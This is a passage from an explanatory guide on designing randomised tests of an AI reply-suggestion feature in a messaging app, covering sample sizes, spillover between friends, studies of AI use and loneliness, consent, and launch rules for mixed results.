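Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from a power of 80%. For an effect of 0.10, n is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10², or about 1,570 people per group. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving up AI assistants altogether changed loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations, so one reply suggester may well have a smaller effect. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

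Measuring loneliness before the test can greatly reduce the required sample size, because the team can remove the variation in final scores that comes from how lonely people were at the start. If the baseline and final scores have a correlation of r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, it falls from 1,570 to about 565. Answers to a one-tap question about yesterday's message would be much less stable. With r = 0.3, the team would still need about 1,430 people.

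Randomising pairs of friends instead of individuals increases the number of participants needed. Two friends' answers tend to resemble each other, so the second adds less information than a stranger's would. For groups of m people whose outcomes correlate at ρ, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For pairs with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.3.

| Design | People needed per group |
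|---|---|
| Individuals, no baseline score | 1,570 |
| Individuals, baseline correlation of 0.8 | 565 |
| Pairs, same baseline, correlation of 0.3 within pairs | 735 |
| The same, if 20% of people drop out | 920 |

The third row assumes that friends' outcomes still correlate at 0.3 after the baseline adjustment. Without a baseline score, randomising pairs would require about 2,040 people per group.

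### When suggestions affect friends too

Ordinary A/B tests assume that one person's version of a product doesn't affect anyone else. This is wrong for a messaging app, where one person's suggestions affect the messages a friend reads. This problem, usually called spillover, can reverse a test's result.

Suppose having suggestions raises a user's sense of closeness by 0.04 points, perhaps because answering is less of a chore, but having friends who all use them lowers it by 0.06, because their replies seem less personal. If the team gives suggestions to a random half of its users, then on average half of each person's friends have them, whichever group the person is in. Closeness rises by 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01 for users with suggestions and falls by 0.03 for users without. The test shows a gain of 0.04, so the team launches. Once everyone has suggestions, closeness is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 lower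 than before the test.

Giving suggestions to both friends in some pairs and to neither in others would have revealed the loss. Adding pairs in which only one friend has suggestions would also separate the effect on the writer from the effect on the recipient. Hohenstein and colleagues produced all these combinations by randomising each partner separately.

Most people have more than one friend, though, so a user may see suggestions in one chat but not in another. The user may notice the difference, and may carry phrases from the first chat into the second. The team could instead randomise whole clusters of people who mostly message one another, such as a sports club. This reduces the spillover, but the trial needs many more people to reach the same precision. With clusters of 30 people and a correlation of only 0.05 between outcomes in the same cluster, it needs 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times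 as many people as a trial that randomises individuals. Some spillover may also remain, because some friends will be in different clusters.

If the feature is already available to everyone, the team can randomly prompt a user's friends to try it and then measure the effect on the user. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a Facebook experiment that encouraged friends to respond to a person's posts, to find out whether getting more responses made that person more active. Observing who gets responses wouldn't answer this. Friends resemble each other and react to the same events, so observational studies tend to exaggerate their influence on each other (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2015). *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) discusses how designs like this can fail if people see who got the prompt. In the messaging app,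 this could happen if a friend mentions that "the app told me to try this."

### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues' November 2026 experiment tested the effects of AI use by blocking 36 AI services with a browser extension. Loneliness fell more among people who stopped for 14 days than among those who stopped for one day (β = −0.10, in standard deviations), and the difference remained two weeks after people could use AI again (β = −0.16). These figures don't show that the effect grew, because the first is an average over the two weeks for all 625 participants and the second covers only the 442 who answered the later survey.

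About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. During the two weeks, the 14-day group had more in-person interactions than the other group (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10), while working time did not change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement, a similar share noticed little or no change, and 9% described a mixed or worse experience. In 8% of answers, people mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

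This matters for writing tools because people often ask each other for help with wording. Someone unsure how to answer a difficult message might ask a sister, and the conversation may do more good than the wording she suggests. A suggestion system could replace that conversation even if it isn't designed as a companion, and measuring the finished message would not reveal the loss. The messaging team should ask its volunteers how often they met or phoned other people or asked them for advice, as well as how their chats went.

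However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing help. Participants gave up AI for everything, including recipes, shopping and work, and some attributed the change to spending less time on their devices. They also knew which group they were in. Those who complied for 14 days earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day, and the extra money could have led them to answer the surveys more positively. Mood didn't change significantly, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

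The evidence for the main effect is also fairly thin. The effect's p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, and small effects that just reach significance tend to be overestimates. The final survey was missing 26% of the one-day group but only 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by analysing all the survey waves together instead of comparing the start with the end. An analysis closer to the plan, which also adjusted for dropout, gave similar estimates. About 19% of the people in the 14-day group who finished the study used AI when they shouldn't have, which would normally make the measured effect smaller.

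The messaging team could borrow the design and remove only the suggestions. It would recruit pairs of friends who already use them, switch the suggestions off for a random half of the pairs, and ask both friends afterward how the next few weeks went. Removing the suggestions isn't quite the reverse of introducing them, since people may have lost some practice at writing in the meantime. But it may soon be the only practical comparison, as people who have never used AI become harder to find.

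### Four weeks of ChatGPT

An earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had every participant use AI and compared different kinds of use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

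On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised less with other people. Nobody in the trial went without AI, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more.

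Comparisons between the nine groups are stronger evidence. After adjustment for time spent, people given either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people given text. But the voices also changed how long people used ChatGPT, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice, and adjusting for something that the treatment changes can distort a randomised comparison. People who type for six minutes a day may be quite different from people who talk to an engaging voice for six minutes. A messaging team would have the same problem if it compared two suggesters "at equal levels of use".

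The effects also seemed to differ between users. Among people with high emotional dependence early on, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those with text. The tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average doesn't explain this difference, because it should affect every group. A more serious doubt is that Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, when the voice could already have affected it.

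Averages can hide harm to a small group. Phang and colleagues also studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and found that most rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs they looked for, such as seeking support, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Suppose a new suggester makes 2% of users lonelier by half a standard deviation and affects no one else. Average loneliness rises by 0.01 standard deviations, and by the formula above the team would need about 157,000 people per group to detect that. It is far more practical to name a few vulnerable groups in advance, such as people who were already lonely, and recruit enough of them. Searching through 20 groups afterwards would produce one false alarm on average, even if the suggester had no effect.

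Dropout was a much bigger problem than in the abstention experiment. Only 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row or returned surveys late, so the results describe people willing to talk to a chatbot every day for a month. The messaging team should keep people in their original group, even if they switch the suggestions off, and pay those who leave to answer one last survey.

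One assumption behind the sample sizes, a baseline correlation of about 0.8, seems realistic for a loneliness scale over a month, because starting loneliness predicted final loneliness in the trial with a coefficient of 0.88.

### Consent, privacy and monitoring after release

Companies routinely run A/B tests on their users, usually without asking. Phang and colleagues argue that tests of emotional wellbeing are different, and that users should know about them and opt in. But volunteers may not be typical users. A team can partly check this by comparing volunteers with other users on data it already has, such as how often they use suggestions.

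In the messaging app, both friends would have to agree to the test, and either should be able to leave without telling the other why. Telling them that the app may suggest words could make them suspicious of each other's messages, but the comparison is still fair if the team tells both groups the same thing. An open test is also more realistic than a secret one if the team plans to disclose the feature when it launches.

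Analysing messages raises a separate privacy problem. For the study of everyday use that accompanied the trial, automated classifiers labelled millions of ChatGPT conversations, and no person read them. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) adds that the process kept only the labels. This limits who sees private messages, but it doesn't replace consent, and it stops researchers from reading a conversation to find out why it received a label. The messaging team could get more detail from volunteers who agree to share chats, and run classifiers on the phone so that other people's messages never leave it.

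A test result also goes out of date when the team changes the language model behind the suggestions. After launch, the team could withhold suggestions from a small random group of consenting pairs for a year and compare them with everyone else after each major change. That comparison would show whether the product as a whole still benefits people, which ordinary usage figures can't show.

The developer could also watch for changes in individual users. Phang and colleagues fitted a line to each heavy user's daily record and found that most users' emotional signs stayed level or declined over time, while a small group's increased. If a user starts sending nearly everything through suggestions, the developer might ask them whether the feature is helping. The trend alone can't show that the app caused the change, since people also change their habits after a breakup or a new job.

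### Deciding when the results are mixed

Most changes tested will improve some measures and not others. Spotify's rule, as Schultzberg and colleagues describe it, is to launch a change only if at least one measure of success improves, every guardrail metric stays within a margin set beforehand, no measure gets significantly worse, and the experiment itself passes its checks. One such check is whether the groups are the sizes they should be.

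The margin matters because "no significant fall" is an easy result to get from a small test. Suppose friends' ratings fall by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.04. The fall isn't significant, because the interval includes zero. But if the team had decided to tolerate a loss of at most 0.05, the guardrail fails, because the interval also includes larger losses.

Requiring every guardrail to pass also makes good changes harder to launch. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing them all. With three guardrails, the chance is 51%. The team should choose a few guardrails that matter and recruit more people than the basic formula suggests.

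Agency needs particular care because people's own reports of it can be wrong. Participants in *Reactive Writers* felt in full control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. Yet one who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted suggestions that criticized it because they "weren't wrong". The team could ask some volunteers to write down what they want to say before any suggestions appear, then compare these notes with the messages they send.

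The decisions in the table follow the team's written goal, which ranks agency first, then relationship quality, then speed. A team with a different ranking could reasonably make different decisions, as long as it makes them before the test.

| Result | Possible explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises, but agency falls | The app is deciding more of what people say | Don't launch. Test hints, or drafts that appear only on request |
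| Agency ratings hold steady, but messages drift from what people planned to say | Writers don't notice the influence | Don't launch. Show suggestions later, or only on request |
| More people stand by their messages the next day, but acceptance falls | People use fewer suggestions and choose them better | Launch if the guardrails pass |
| Writers benefit, but friends' ratings fall beyond the margin | Replies seem out of character, or friends suspect the app | Don't launch |
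| Writers benefit, but friends' ratings are inconclusive | Too few friends answered | Run a larger test. Extend this one only if the plan allowed for it |
| The average is unchanged, but people who were already lonely get lonelier | Quick replies replace longer conversations | Pause, and repeat the test with more people from that group |
| Chats become warmer, but friends meet and phone less | Texting replaces other contact | Delay the launch and ask both friends whether they feel as close |
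| One language group gains and another loses | The suggestions fit one group's manners | Launch only where people gain, and redesign the rest |
| Ratings rise in the first month and return to normal by the sixth | The feature was new | Don't count it as a benefit to relationships. Launch only if another lasting benefit justifies it |
| Everything improves, but far more people left the group with the new version | Unhappy users didn't answer the last survey | Treat the result as unreliable, and contact the people who left |
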